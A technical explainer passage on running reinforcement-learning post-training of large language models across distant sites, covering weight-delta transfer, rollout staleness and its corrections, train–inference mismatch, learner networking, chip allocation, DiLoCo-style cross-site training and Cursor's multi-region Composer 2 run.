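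RL developers have their own reasons to keep the learning rate low. In the PULSE experiments, training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. But those experiments used GRPO on small models, and other set-ups may tolerate higher rates.

The optimiser matters because Adam limits how far a weight can move in one update, to about 1.4 times the learning rate with the settings that DeepSeek and many others use. Plain gradient descent multiplies the learning rate by the gradient, so a sudden large gradient can change many stored weights at once. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* warns that its results may not carry over to Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales whole blocks of weights together. This could matter for large runs, since Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon.

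The number format has a large effect too. In one GRPO run, Hu and colleagues compared four formats:

| Format | Stored weights that changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (the master copy) | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has three more bits for the digits, so its values are eight times more finely spaced. Sites that store weights in FP16 therefore need deltas about four times larger. With FP8, which uses one byte per weight, about 700 million weights in a trillion-weight model would change per update. At three bytes per changed weight, the delta would be about 2 GB, in line with the few gigabytes that Cursor sent for Composer 2. The Fireworks deltas were about ten times larger, perhaps because of a higher learning rate or a less compact encoding.

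The learner and the rollout sites don't have to use the same number format. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run with a bf16 learner and 14 Macs that generated rollouts with 8-bit integers. Its updates were about 110 times smaller than a full snapshot.

Deltas offer little benefit on a fast enough network. *AuroraRL* took 7 to 12 seconds to extract and send a delta for its 8-billion-weight model, about as long as it took to transfer Kimi K2's full weights within one cluster.

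## Training on rollouts from an older policy

Even a small delta takes time to reach a distant site, and a long rollout takes time to finish. In asynchronous RL, the learner keeps updating the weights during that time, so the rollouts it gets back come from an older policy. A rollout's staleness is the number of weight updates the learner has made since the version of the policy that generated it.

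### How the lag builds up

Suppose the learner updates the weights every 4 minutes, new weights take 3 minutes to reach a rollout site, and a rollout takes 18 minutes.

| Time | Learner | Rollout site |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Finishes version 10 and sends it out | |
| 0:03 | | Receives version 10 and starts a rollout |
| 0:04 to 0:20 | Finishes versions 11 to 15 | Keeps generating with version 10 |
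| 0:21 | Is computing version 16 | Finishes the rollout and sends it back |
| 0:24 | Finishes version 16 and starts the next update, using the rollout | |

The rollout came from version 10 and goes into an update of version 16, so its staleness is 6. At a site next to the learner, with no transfer time, the rollout would start at 0:00, finish at 0:18 and go into the update that begins at 0:20, so its staleness would be 5. Distance adds only one update here, and most of the lag comes from the length of the rollout. If the learner sent a full snapshot that took 15 minutes to arrive, staleness would rise to 9.

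The example assumes that the learner uses each rollout as soon as it can. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while finished rollouts wait in a queue. When the generating chips in their runs outpaced the learner, the queue grew, and every update made all the waiting rollouts one version older. Their system discards the surplus. Discarding by age alone would mostly remove long rollouts, which tend to come from hard problems, so the system also checks how far the policy's probabilities for the text have moved. On maths problems, it matched synchronous RL with 47% less chip time.

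GRPO also adds a delay because it scores rollouts in groups. In *Li²SAO* (2026), each group had eight rollouts, and the first to finish could not enter an update until the slowest was done.

### Why old rollouts mislead the learner

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. When the rollouts are stale, that average reflects the old policy. If the policy has since stopped making some mistake, part of the update will still go toward correcting it.

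The usual correction is the importance weight, which is the probability the current policy gives to some tokens divided by the probability the old policy gave them. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.6, the weight is 1.2 and the token counts for more. If the current policy gives it 0.4, the weight is 0.8 and the token counts for less. The weights average exactly 1 over everything the old policy might have written, so the correction is right on average. With a limited number of rollouts, though, a few huge weights can dominate the result.

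A rollout's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences compound. A thousand tokens with a weight of 1.01 each give a rollout weight of about 21,000. The table shows a less extreme, artificial case in which a policy writes 1,000 tokens, each a choice between two options. The old policy chose the two with equal probability, and the current policy drifts away from that. Effective sample size is a standard measure of how many fresh rollouts would be as informative as the weighted stale ones. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

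| Current policy's split | Standard deviation of rollout weights | Effective sample size of 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 512 |
| 51:49 | 0.7 | 343 |
| 52:48 | 2.0 | 104 |
| 53:47 | 5.9 | 14 |

GRPO avoids the product by giving each token its own weight. This keeps the weights moderate, but they don't account for whether the current policy would have written the text before that token.

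*GEPO* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of delay in real training runs on maths problems. Longer delays came with a larger gap between the two policies, a wider spread of weights, and more error in the learner's estimate of which rollouts were better than average.

### Limiting the lag or correcting for it

The simplest remedy is a cap on staleness. The system in *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) enforces one by dividing the number of rollouts started so far by the batch size and holding back new rollouts if the result would run too far ahead of the learner's current version. With batches of 512, a learner at version 10 and a cap of 8, the sites could start 9,728 rollouts in total before waiting for version 11. A tight cap leaves chips idle whenever a few rollouts run long, so Fu and colleagues recommend a loose cap combined with a better correction.

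AReaL corrects for stale rollouts by changing clipping, which caps how far an update can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed by, say, 20% in the direction the reward favours, the learner ignores that token. Ordinary clipping measures this change from the policy that made the rollout, so stale rollouts keep the learner close to an outdated policy. AReaL still uses the old policy for the importance weight, but measures the change from the policy just before the current training step. The learner therefore has to recompute every token's probability when a batch arrives.

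Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping on a 1.5-billion-weight model, using the 2024 AIME problems. The model scored 29.3% before training.

| Maximum staleness, in training steps | Score with ordinary clipping | Score with AReaL's clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

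Each score comes from a single run, and the 23.3% probably reflects one that went badly wrong, since runs with higher caps scored better. The right-hand column is steadier and shows little loss up to a staleness of 8. Asynchronous training also cut the time for a run of this size from 41 hours to 14.8.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) instead makes rollouts fresher by updating the weights partway through. The generating chips pause briefly, load the new version, and continue the same text. In the timeline above, versions 11 to 14 would arrive at 0:07, 0:11, 0:15 and 0:19, while the rollout was still running. Its first tokens would still be six updates old when the learner used them, but its last would be only two updates old, and the average age would fall from 6 to about 4.2.

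Piché and colleagues tested PipelineRL by training a 7-billion-weight model on maths problems with 128 H100 chips. It reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at a time. PipelineRL's oldest tokens were staler than any in the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with 8 updates per batch of rollouts. The chips were connected by a fast internal network, and over a wide-area link each new version of the model would arrive later, so the gain in freshness would be smaller.

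*GEPO* aims to reduce the spread of the weights. An ordinary weight divides by the old policy's probability for the rollout, so it becomes huge when that probability is very low. GEPO divides instead by an average of the old policy's probabilities for all the rollouts on the same question, in which likelier rollouts count for more. Suppose the old policy gave two rollouts probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, and the current policy gives them 0.3 and 0.05. The ordinary weights are 0.75 and 5. The group average is (0.4² + 0.01²) ÷ (0.4 + 0.01), or 0.39, so the GEPO weights are 0.77 and 0.13. This keeps any single rollout from taking over the update, but the correction is no longer right on average. The second rollout, for example, has become more likely, yet its weight is below 1.

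Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with one learner machine and four rollout machines, under simulated network delays of up to 30 minutes, or 64 updates. They compared GEPO with GRPO and with GSPO, a GRPO variant that gives each rollout a single weight. Scores are averages over four maths benchmarks, on which the model scored 54.1% before this training.

| Method | Best score, no delay | Best score, long delay | Final score, long delay |
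|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8% | 56.6% | 55.8% |
| GSPO | 60.5% | 58.4% | 46.4% |
| GEPO | 65.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |

With long delays, GRPO stayed stable but learned little, and GSPO ended up worse than the untrained model. GEPO kept most of its gain, though its performance dipped late in one run. Only the delayed runs included a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so comparing them with the runs without delay doesn't exactly isolate the effect of delay.

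### How many rollout workers keep the learner busy

An operator can also choose a staleness limit first and then rent enough machines to suit it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, give a rule for the number of rollouts per second that the machines must produce together:

rollouts per second ≥ k × R ÷ (k × T − B)

R is the number of rollouts the learner uses per training step, T is the time a step takes, B is the time needed to get new weights onto the workers, and k is the number of steps between transfers. For a staleness limit of S steps, ECHO-2 sets k to S − 1. Over k steps the learner uses k × R rollouts in k × T seconds, and the rule assumes that workers generate nothing for B of those seconds. This is cautious, because workers can keep generating with their old weights while the new ones arrive.

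For an 8-billion-weight model, Song, Chen and colleagues measured steps of about 1,631 seconds and, in one test, a transfer time of 1,437 seconds. The transfer was slow because ECHO-2 sends full snapshots and each worker could download at only 100 megabits a second. If a step uses 2,048 rollouts and each worker finishes one every four seconds, the rule gives:

| Staleness limit | Steps between transfers | Rollouts needed per second | Workers |
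|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10.6 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 7 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 3 saves 34 workers. Raising it further saves few, because the learner would need 6 workers even if transfers took no time. ECHO-2 requires a limit of at least 3. With weight deltas, 6 workers would be enough even with a transfer after every step, because a 202 MB delta, the size *AuroraRL* sent for a model this large, would take 16 seconds to transfer.

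In the tests, the learner ran on four A100 data-centre chips and the rollouts on rented RTX 5090 gaming cards, which cost $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for an A100. For the 8-billion-weight model, ECHO-2 reached a given AIME accuracy for 33 to 36% less money than systems that ran everything on eight A100s. Average scores over five maths benchmarks were about the same, at 35.8% for ECHO-2 and 35.3% for the synchronous system. With a 4-billion-weight model, they were 33.6% and 34.1%.

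The saving was much smaller for a 32-billion-weight model, where ECHO-2 was compared with Prime Intellect's software, which also separates generation from learning. ECHO-2 used 76 gaming cards over a wide-area network, and Prime Intellect's software used ten H100s on a fast local one. A run of 100 steps cost $1,826 with ECHO-2, 4.6% less than the $1,914 with Prime Intellect's software, and rewards were similar throughout. Most of the larger saving therefore seems to come from moving generation to cheap cards rather than from ECHO-2's scheduling.

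### How much lag is tolerable

Published results disagree widely on how old the policy can be before training suffers. ECHO-2 stayed within about 5% of synchronous training with lag limits up to 6 steps and diverged at 11. Piché and colleagues found that their conventional system learned equally well with 8 or 16 updates per batch of rollouts, became unstable at 32 and diverged at 64. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), PipelineRL-style training did equally well with lag settings of 4 and 8. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method without importance weights. Its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.7% as the interval between weight transfers grew from 8 updates to 128, though the model had only 1.7 billion weights.

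The least encouraging result comes from software engineering. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) describes training a model to fix problems in real code repositories, in up to 100 rounds of commands. NVIDIA's production runs on other tasks use rollouts up to four steps old, but in preliminary experiments its engineers found that four steps was too old for the software-engineering tasks. The case study gives no scores, so it's hard to tell how much the older rollouts hurt training or whether a better correction would have prevented the harm. The finding still matters for dispersed RL, because long coding tasks are where rollouts take longest and staleness is hardest to avoid. NVIDIA's software-engineering steps took about 20 minutes, compared with about seven for its other tasks.

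Two other large coding runs, reported in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), used a looser cap of 16 steps to train a 235-billion-weight model and the larger GLM-5. They are weak evidence that a lag of 16 steps is safe, because the actual lag may have been well below the cap. The learner spent 30% of the first run and 74% of the second waiting for rollouts, so it made fewer updates while each rollout was in progress. Reward also stayed flat in the GLM-5 run, mainly because the tasks were too easy.

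Some of the disagreement comes from how papers count lag. Fu and colleagues count AReaL's lag in training steps, each of which contains several weight updates, so a lag of 8 steps is a good deal more than 8 updates. A step in ECHO-2 contains two updates.

The learning rate probably matters more. The gap between two policies depends on how many updates separate them and how far each update moves the weights. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using uncorrected GRPO on a 3-billion-weight model. They found that doubling the interval between weight transfers roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

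| Updates between transfers | Highest learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 millionths | 0.5 millionths |
| 16 | 0.1 millionths | 0.2 millionths |
| 32 | 0.08 millionths | 0.1 millionths |

The limit varies between set-ups. Piché and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, which on these figures would be safe only with a transfer about every second update, yet their conventional system was stable with a transfer every 16 updates. They used bigger batches and a different algorithm, and they capped importance weights at 5. Where the rule does hold, a low learning rate helps dispersed RL by allowing less frequent transfers and keeping weight deltas small, but it also slows learning.

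Short tests can also miss a later collapse. At 0.1 millionths and 32 updates between transfers, the model improved at first and collapsed only after 320 updates. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 8 reached a higher peak score than one with a lag of 1 (about 0.34 against 0.30), then fell to 0.14 by step 449. Stopping the comparison at the peak would have wrongly favored the lag of 8.

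For maths problems, a lag of up to about 8 steps looks safe with a suitable correction and a low learning rate. There is too little published evidence to give a figure for long tasks with many tool calls.

### Mismatch between identical weights

The differences in software and number format that make router replay necessary also change token probabilities, even when the learner and a rollout site have the same version of the policy. According to Chen and colleagues, developers often generate in FP8 and train in bf16. The importance weight then combines the effects of rounding and staleness, and the learner cannot separate them.

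Using the same format at both ends doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Just above 2.0, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.015625 apart. Adding 0.0078125 to 2.0 gives a number halfway between two of them, which rounds back to 2.0, so adding it twice still gives 2.0. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.015625, and the total is 2.015625. A generating chip works through a rollout one token at a time, while the learner processes the whole text at once, so their software usually adds numbers in different orders.

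In November 2026, Google engineers removed this mismatch on 64 TPU v5p chips (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*). They fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, and made the learner and the generating software calculate the final probabilities the same way. They also had the learner run the generating software's own code when processing a rollout, with separate rules for computing gradients. With the same weights, the two sides then gave every sampled token the same probability, down to the last bit.

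To find where errors entered, the engineers compared three sets of probabilities: those recorded during generation, those the generating software computed afterward from the finished text, and those the learner computed. A difference between the first two suggests an error in the generating software, while a difference between the last two suggests a mismatch between that software and the learner.

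The result would be harder to reproduce in a dispersed run because it depends on controlling the arithmetic on both the learner and the workers. ECHO-2's A100 learner and RTX 5090 workers, for example, are different chips running different software. Sites that generate with FP8 to save memory can't match a bf16 learner bit for bit, so their operators still need importance weights or some other correction, even when new model weights arrive without delay.

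## The learner, which still needs a fast local network

A rollout that reaches the learner a few updates late is still useful, because the learner can correct for its age. But the chips inside the learner share the work on every token, so if one of them gets its data late, the others have to wait.

### What the learner's chips send one another

Cursor's Composer 2 run is a good example of how a learner divides up a very large model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, during RL Cursor spread the experts of each layer over groups of eight chips and divided each long rollout among eight chips.

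The experts cause most of the traffic. Each chip holds 48 of a layer's 384 experts, so on average seven of the eight that process a token are on other chips. The chip that has the token sends each of those seven the token's current state, which in this family of models is a list of 7,168 numbers, and gets back a list of the same length. Cursor used one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Each token therefore causes about 150 kilobytes of traffic per layer (7 × 7,168 × 3 bytes), or 9 MB over 60 expert layers. To compute gradients, the learner then works through the layers in reverse, which moves roughly as much data again.

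For a batch of 4,096 rollouts with 50,000 tokens each, the learner's chips exchange about 3,700 TB, compared with 1 TB for a full snapshot of the model. Sending the 3,700 TB over a 10 Gbps link would take 34 days. Each of the 72 chips in an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack can exchange 1.8 TB a second with the others. If 1,000 such chips shared the batch, the transfers would take about four seconds at full speed.

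Real systems fall well short of full speed. Sul, Brown and colleagues report in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that mixture-of-experts layers could take more than half of all training time at Cursor, and that communication had become the limiting factor. They wrote a single program that moves tokens and runs the experts at the same time, which made training on several racks 1.41 times faster. Part of the gain came from having each chip fetch the tokens it needs. A chip that waits for others to send tokens also has to wait for their signals that the data is complete. In their tests, those signals took 103 microseconds, compared with 18 when chips fetched the tokens themselves. A 200-millisecond round trip between continents is nearly 2,000 times longer than the 103-microsecond delay.

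Splitting a rollout among chips adds a smaller flow of data. The model processes each token using information about every earlier token, so each chip needs data from the chips that hold the other parts of the text. Cursor's chips exchange this information in compressed form and expand it locally. In Kimi K2's design, the compressed form is 512 numbers per token per layer. At two bytes per number, sending it to seven other chips over 61 layers takes about 440 kilobytes per token, a twentieth of the experts' forward traffic.

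Later tokens also take more work because they have more text before them. Cursor evens this out by cutting the rollout into 16 pieces and giving each chip one early piece and one late one. The first chip gets pieces 1 and 16, the second gets 2 and 15, and so on.

The last flow is the gradients, which the replicas average over the cluster's RDMA network. Such networks carry 200 to 400 Gbps per link with delays of a few microseconds, according to the cloud company Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. Rollouts vary a lot in length, so Cursor repacks them before every update to give each replica about the same amount of work.

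The learner also holds much more data than a rollout site does. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, trains all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. The chips hold the 5.6 TB of working weights. Ordinary memory holds the master copy, Adam's two running averages and a buffer for gradients. Together these took 12 bytes per weight before the engineers removed most of the buffer by sending gradients over in small pieces and updating the weights piece by piece. This works because Adam treats each weight separately.

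Chip memory was the other problem. With about 100,000 tokens on a chip, PyTorch, the standard training software, kept over 100 GB of intermediate results for a single simple function inside the experts. Feng and Bertoncini rewrote the function to keep only its input and recompute the rest, which saved about 90 GB of each chip's 270 GB. The two changes together cut the number of chips per training replica by about 40%.

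A complete checkpoint, which the run can restart from, is about 28 TB. At the 5 to 6 GB a second that Applied Compute saw from shared storage, saving one would take 75 to 90 minutes, though bypassing the operating system's file cache made this 2.2 to 4.4 times faster. Sending a checkpoint to another site over a 10 Gbps link would take more than six hours, so moving a learner is much harder than adding a rollout site.

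### How many chips generate and how many learn

In asynchronous RL, the slower of generation and learning sets the pace. A developer who wants to waste as few chips as possible gives each side enough of them to finish a batch in the same time. Suppose a batch requires G generated tokens. The generating chips need G ÷ (generating chips × D) seconds, where D is the number of tokens per second that one chip produces. The learner may discard some rollouts, may go over the rest more than once, and also has to process the text that the model read along the way, such as questions and tool output. It needs G × f × p × (1 + r) ÷ (learner chips × T) seconds, where:

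- f is the fraction of generated tokens that the learner uses
- p is the number of passes over each rollout
- r is the number of tokens read for each token generated
- T is the number of tokens per second that one learner chip can train on

Setting the two times equal gives the balanced split:

generating chips ÷ learner chips = T ÷ (D × f × p × (1 + r))

Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, use this rule, without f and p, as a first guess for dividing the chips that train SWE-1.6, a coding model from Cognition. As an illustration, suppose a chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second or train on 4,000, the learner uses every rollout once, and the model reads very little text. Four chips then generate for every one that trains, so the generation share is 80%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

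| Change | Generating to learner chips | Generation share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Learner discards half the rollouts | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Learner makes two passes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Model reads one token for each one it generates | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Generation is 2.5 times faster | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

The last row is realistic. Baronio and colleagues generated rollouts 2 to 3 times faster by switching to a 4-bit number format, after changing their training method to cope with the larger mismatch between the generating chips and the learner. They also send every request in a rollout to the same chips, which can then keep the earlier text in memory. Otherwise the chips would have to process the whole history again at every tool call, and D would fall.

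Generation needs a large share of the chips only if it uses them inefficiently. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as generating it, because training runs the model forward and then computes gradients, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward run. If chips calculated equally fast at both jobs, a balanced system would have one generating chip for every three learner chips. A split of four generating chips to one learner chip therefore implies that a learner chip does about 12 times as many calculations per second as a generating chip, which spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

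INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's open run, matches the illustration. Its rollout machines used four times as much compute as its learner, partly because, according to Epoch AI, it threw away groups of rollouts that gave no training signal. The weight-transfer tests described earlier used a smaller share of their compute to generate rollouts. Hu and colleagues split their 128 chips evenly between learning and generation, and ByteDance used 16 chips for learning and 8 for generation.

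Some large runs have had too few generating chips. Chen and colleagues described two coding runs in which the learner waited 30% and 74% of the time. Generation would have had to be about 1.4 and 3.8 times faster, respectively, to keep the learner busy. More chips would help only if the delay came from generating text, because they would also sit idle if rollouts were waiting for test suites to finish.

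Adding generating chips makes the rollouts staler by the time the learner uses them. Baronio and colleagues estimate the typical lag as the number of rollouts in progress divided by the number the learner uses per update. If 64 replicas each work on 64 rollouts and an update uses 512, the lag is about eight updates. Doubling the replicas without speeding up the learner would double the lag to 16. The rule for the best split leaves out this lag and the time it takes to send out new weights, because Baronio and colleagues consider both unimportant in their system. An operator using a slow wide-area link would have to allow for both.

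### The smallest useful rollout site

Each replica has to stay at one site, so the model's size sets a minimum size for a rollout site. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes 1 TB of chip memory, not counting space for the text in progress. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB, so one replica needs at least two servers with a fast connection between them. The RTX 5090 gaming cards that ECHO-2 rented have 32 GB each, so one replica would need more than 30 of them in one place.

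Newer chips and smaller number formats reduce the minimum. Feng and Bertoncini used Nvidia's B300, which has about 270 GB of memory per chip, or 2.2 TB in an eight-chip server. A replica of Kimi K3 needs four of these servers at two bytes per weight. In a 4-bit format, it runs well on two and can fit on one.

Rounding this heavily could have made the rollouts less useful for training, but Feng and Bertoncini found that the learner's probabilities differed from the generating chips' by about as much with the 4-bit format as with bf16. They suspect that Kimi K3 tolerates rounding unusually well because only 47% of the weights it uses for a token are in the 4-bit format, compared with about 97% for GLM-5.2.

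The model needs at least one server to hold it, and an efficient site may need much more hardware. DeepSeek's smallest unit for running DeepSeek-V3, which has fewer weights than Kimi K2, has 320 chips. Spreading the experts over more chips lets each chip process more tokens for the same expert at once, which uses its computing power better. A developer can therefore place rollouts at many modest data centres, but a single home machine is not enough for the largest models.

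### Splitting the learner across sites

The traffic for experts and for slices of long rollouts occurs at every layer, so it has to stay within one site. Gradients could travel between sites, because sites that each hold complete replicas need to exchange them only once per update. This is easier in RL than in pretraining because the updates are further apart. Applied Compute's Kimi K3 run completed 50 steps within a day, an average of at most 29 minutes each. At two bytes per number, the gradients take up 5.6 TB, which two sites could exchange in about 7.5 minutes over a 100 Gbps link. If the learner had to wait for the transfer, each step would take at least a quarter longer. Weight deltas would not shrink this traffic, because nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient.

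To use slower links, the sites have to exchange less. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 for pretraining. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start and sends the difference.
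4. A second optimiser treats the average difference as a gradient and applies it to the starting weights. It includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement.
5. All sites load the result and start again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500. The original DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality at that interval, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI, using later measurements, estimates that a run across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one, though no run has come close to testing that.

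Much of the loss comes from the sites moving in different directions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that the weight changes from separate groups of chips are almost at right angles to one another. Averaging eight such changes of equal length gives one 35% as long, and averaging 16 gives one 25% as long, so the model moves less the more groups there are. To correct this, the paper averages the lengths and directions separately, then combines them. For a 2-billion-weight model trained by 16 groups, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

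Decoupled DiLoCo also changes when the exchange happens. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges them in turn, one per step, which keeps traffic on the link steady while training continues. A program running on ordinary processors combines the pieces as they arrive. It waits briefly for slow groups, then goes ahead without them, and it gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

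The paper's main comparison uses a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model trained at eight data centres, with one-second steps. To keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, ordinary synchronous training would need 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo 0.84 Gbps. Exchanging one piece out of 24 cuts the required speed by a factor of 24, and sending four bits per number instead of 16 cuts it by another factor of four. Most of the remaining reduction probably comes from spreading each exchange over two steps. The required speed should grow in proportion to the model's size and fall as steps get longer, so Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 8 Gbps for a trillion-weight model with 20-second steps.

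Google DeepMind has also used the system to train a 12-billion-weight model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, over links it puts at 2 to 5 Gbps (Google DeepMind, 2026). Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data centre. Synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a company planning a synchronous run would reserve much faster links.

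The quality results are good with up to eight groups. The table gives average scores for 2-billion-weight models, each trained on 26 billion tokens without simulated failures.

| Groups of chips | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (synchronous) | 55.1 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 | 54.5 | 33.6 |

These runs were short. With 1.3 trillion tokens, eight groups scored slightly higher than synchronous training, at 64.9 against 64.5 on text and 52.1 against 50.6 on images. Douillard and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the loss at 16 groups as well. The largest model in their quality comparisons had 9 billion weights, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K2, so these results are weak evidence about the biggest models.

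Splitting a learner into separate groups also makes a run less vulnerable to hardware failures, which could be a reason to do it even within one building. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that some chip fails about every 26 seconds. Synchronous training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Training with eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, because a failure interrupts only one group.

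DiLoCo works less well over slow links when the sites have different hardware. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model of 150 million weights on four different chips. The chips were in one data centre, but software limited their connections to 580 to 940 megabits a second, the speeds the researchers had measured between distant cloud regions. With an exchange every 50 steps, the chips spent 65.8% of their time waiting for data, and the fastest chip spent another 20.9% waiting for slower ones. An asynchronous variant that doesn't wait for slow sites ended with 11.7% worse perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

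Shin and colleagues reduced the traffic almost 32-fold by sending only the sign of each number, plus one average size for each block of weights. Their model reached a given perplexity up to 70% sooner than with existing methods. But Douillard and colleagues found that although going from 16 bits per number to 4 hardly changed how well their model predicted unseen text, at 1 bit its error rose by 83%. The two teams used different optimisers and different ways of recovering the sizes, so one-bit exchanges may work only with particular settings. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead lets the sites agree only approximately at each exchange, which helps when links are slow or fail. Its tests used models with up to about a billion weights.

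### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

All of these DiLoCo experiments were in pretraining, where every site can draw on a fixed store of text. In RL, the policy generates its own training data, so when the sites' weights drift apart, the data each site learns from changes too.

If two learner sites each make 24 updates between exchanges and the rollout sites always use the merged weights, the last update before each exchange trains on rollouts from weights at least 23 updates old. That is well beyond the lag of about 8 steps that seems safe for maths problems. Each learner site could instead send its own weights to its own rollout sites after every update. The rollouts would then be fresh, but each site would still start a round with rollouts from its own pre-merge policy, and the merged policy might assign quite different probabilities to them.

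The merge also bypasses clipping, which caps how far an update can move the policy, because clipping acts only within a site. The second optimiser then updates the merged weights, and its momentum can move them further than any single site did. This speeds up learning in pretraining, but it might be dangerous in RL, where too high a learning rate can make the policy collapse hundreds of updates later.

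On the other hand, RL uses very low learning rates, so the policies at two sites should drift apart much less than two copies of a model in pretraining. RL also needs far less bandwidth. By the same scaling as before, a trillion-weight policy updated every four minutes would need only about 0.7 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo. Developers could therefore exchange weights every few updates instead of every 24, which would limit the drift and still fit on a modest link.

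After pretraining three 5-billion-weight models, Douillard and colleagues gave each the same light version of the later training that Google uses for its Gemma 4 models. Two had been pretrained with Decoupled DiLoCo, one of them under simulated failures, and the third synchronously. The synchronous model scored higher on a knowledge test (21.4, against 18.6 and 18.3) but lower on maths (23.8, against 35.4 and 28.7). The gap of nearly seven points between the two DiLoCo models on maths suggests that the scores are noisy. The results suggest that a model pretrained across several sites can go on to normal later training, but they give no evidence about splitting the learner during RL.

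Developers have less reason to split an RL learner. If generation uses 80% of the chips, a 10,000-chip run needs only 2,000 for the learner, about the size of the single cluster on which DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3.

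## Commercial training runs spread over several regions

Cursor and Cognition, which both sell AI coding tools, have each trained trillion-parameter models with one learner cluster and rollout sites on more than one continent. Both companies say they did this because large clusters in one place were hard to rent.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, having further pretrained Kimi K2.5 on code and then trained it with RL on software tasks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the RL run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. One cluster did all the learning, GPUs in the United States and Europe generated rollouts, and the CPUs ran the simulated computers on which the model worked.

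In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, explains the choice by saying that very large contiguous clusters are hard to find on the market, but a company can pick up small ones all over the world. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the generating chips, adds that a cluster twice the size of Cursor's would have been much harder to find. He describes the conventional layout as one cluster on a costly fast network, with a third of the chips for the learner and two-thirds for generation. Generating rollouts elsewhere shrinks the cluster that needs this network, and the generating chips can be of different types and in smaller groups.

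When few customers were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, Cursor also used some of the chips serving it to generate rollouts. This may explain why counts of the sites differ. Cassano speaks of four clusters in the interview, but Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* quotes him elsewhere as saying "3 (sometimes 4)".

Each training step took 5 to 15 minutes. After each one, Cursor sent a delta through ordinary cloud storage, so the rollout clusters never connected directly to the learner. The technical report gives the size of the deltas as a few gigabytes. Dzhulgakov's rougher figure, a twentieth of the model, would be 50 GB, and delivering that within a minute would take 6.7 Gbps. He says delivery usually took less than a minute and a few minutes at worst, and that the chips then paused for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

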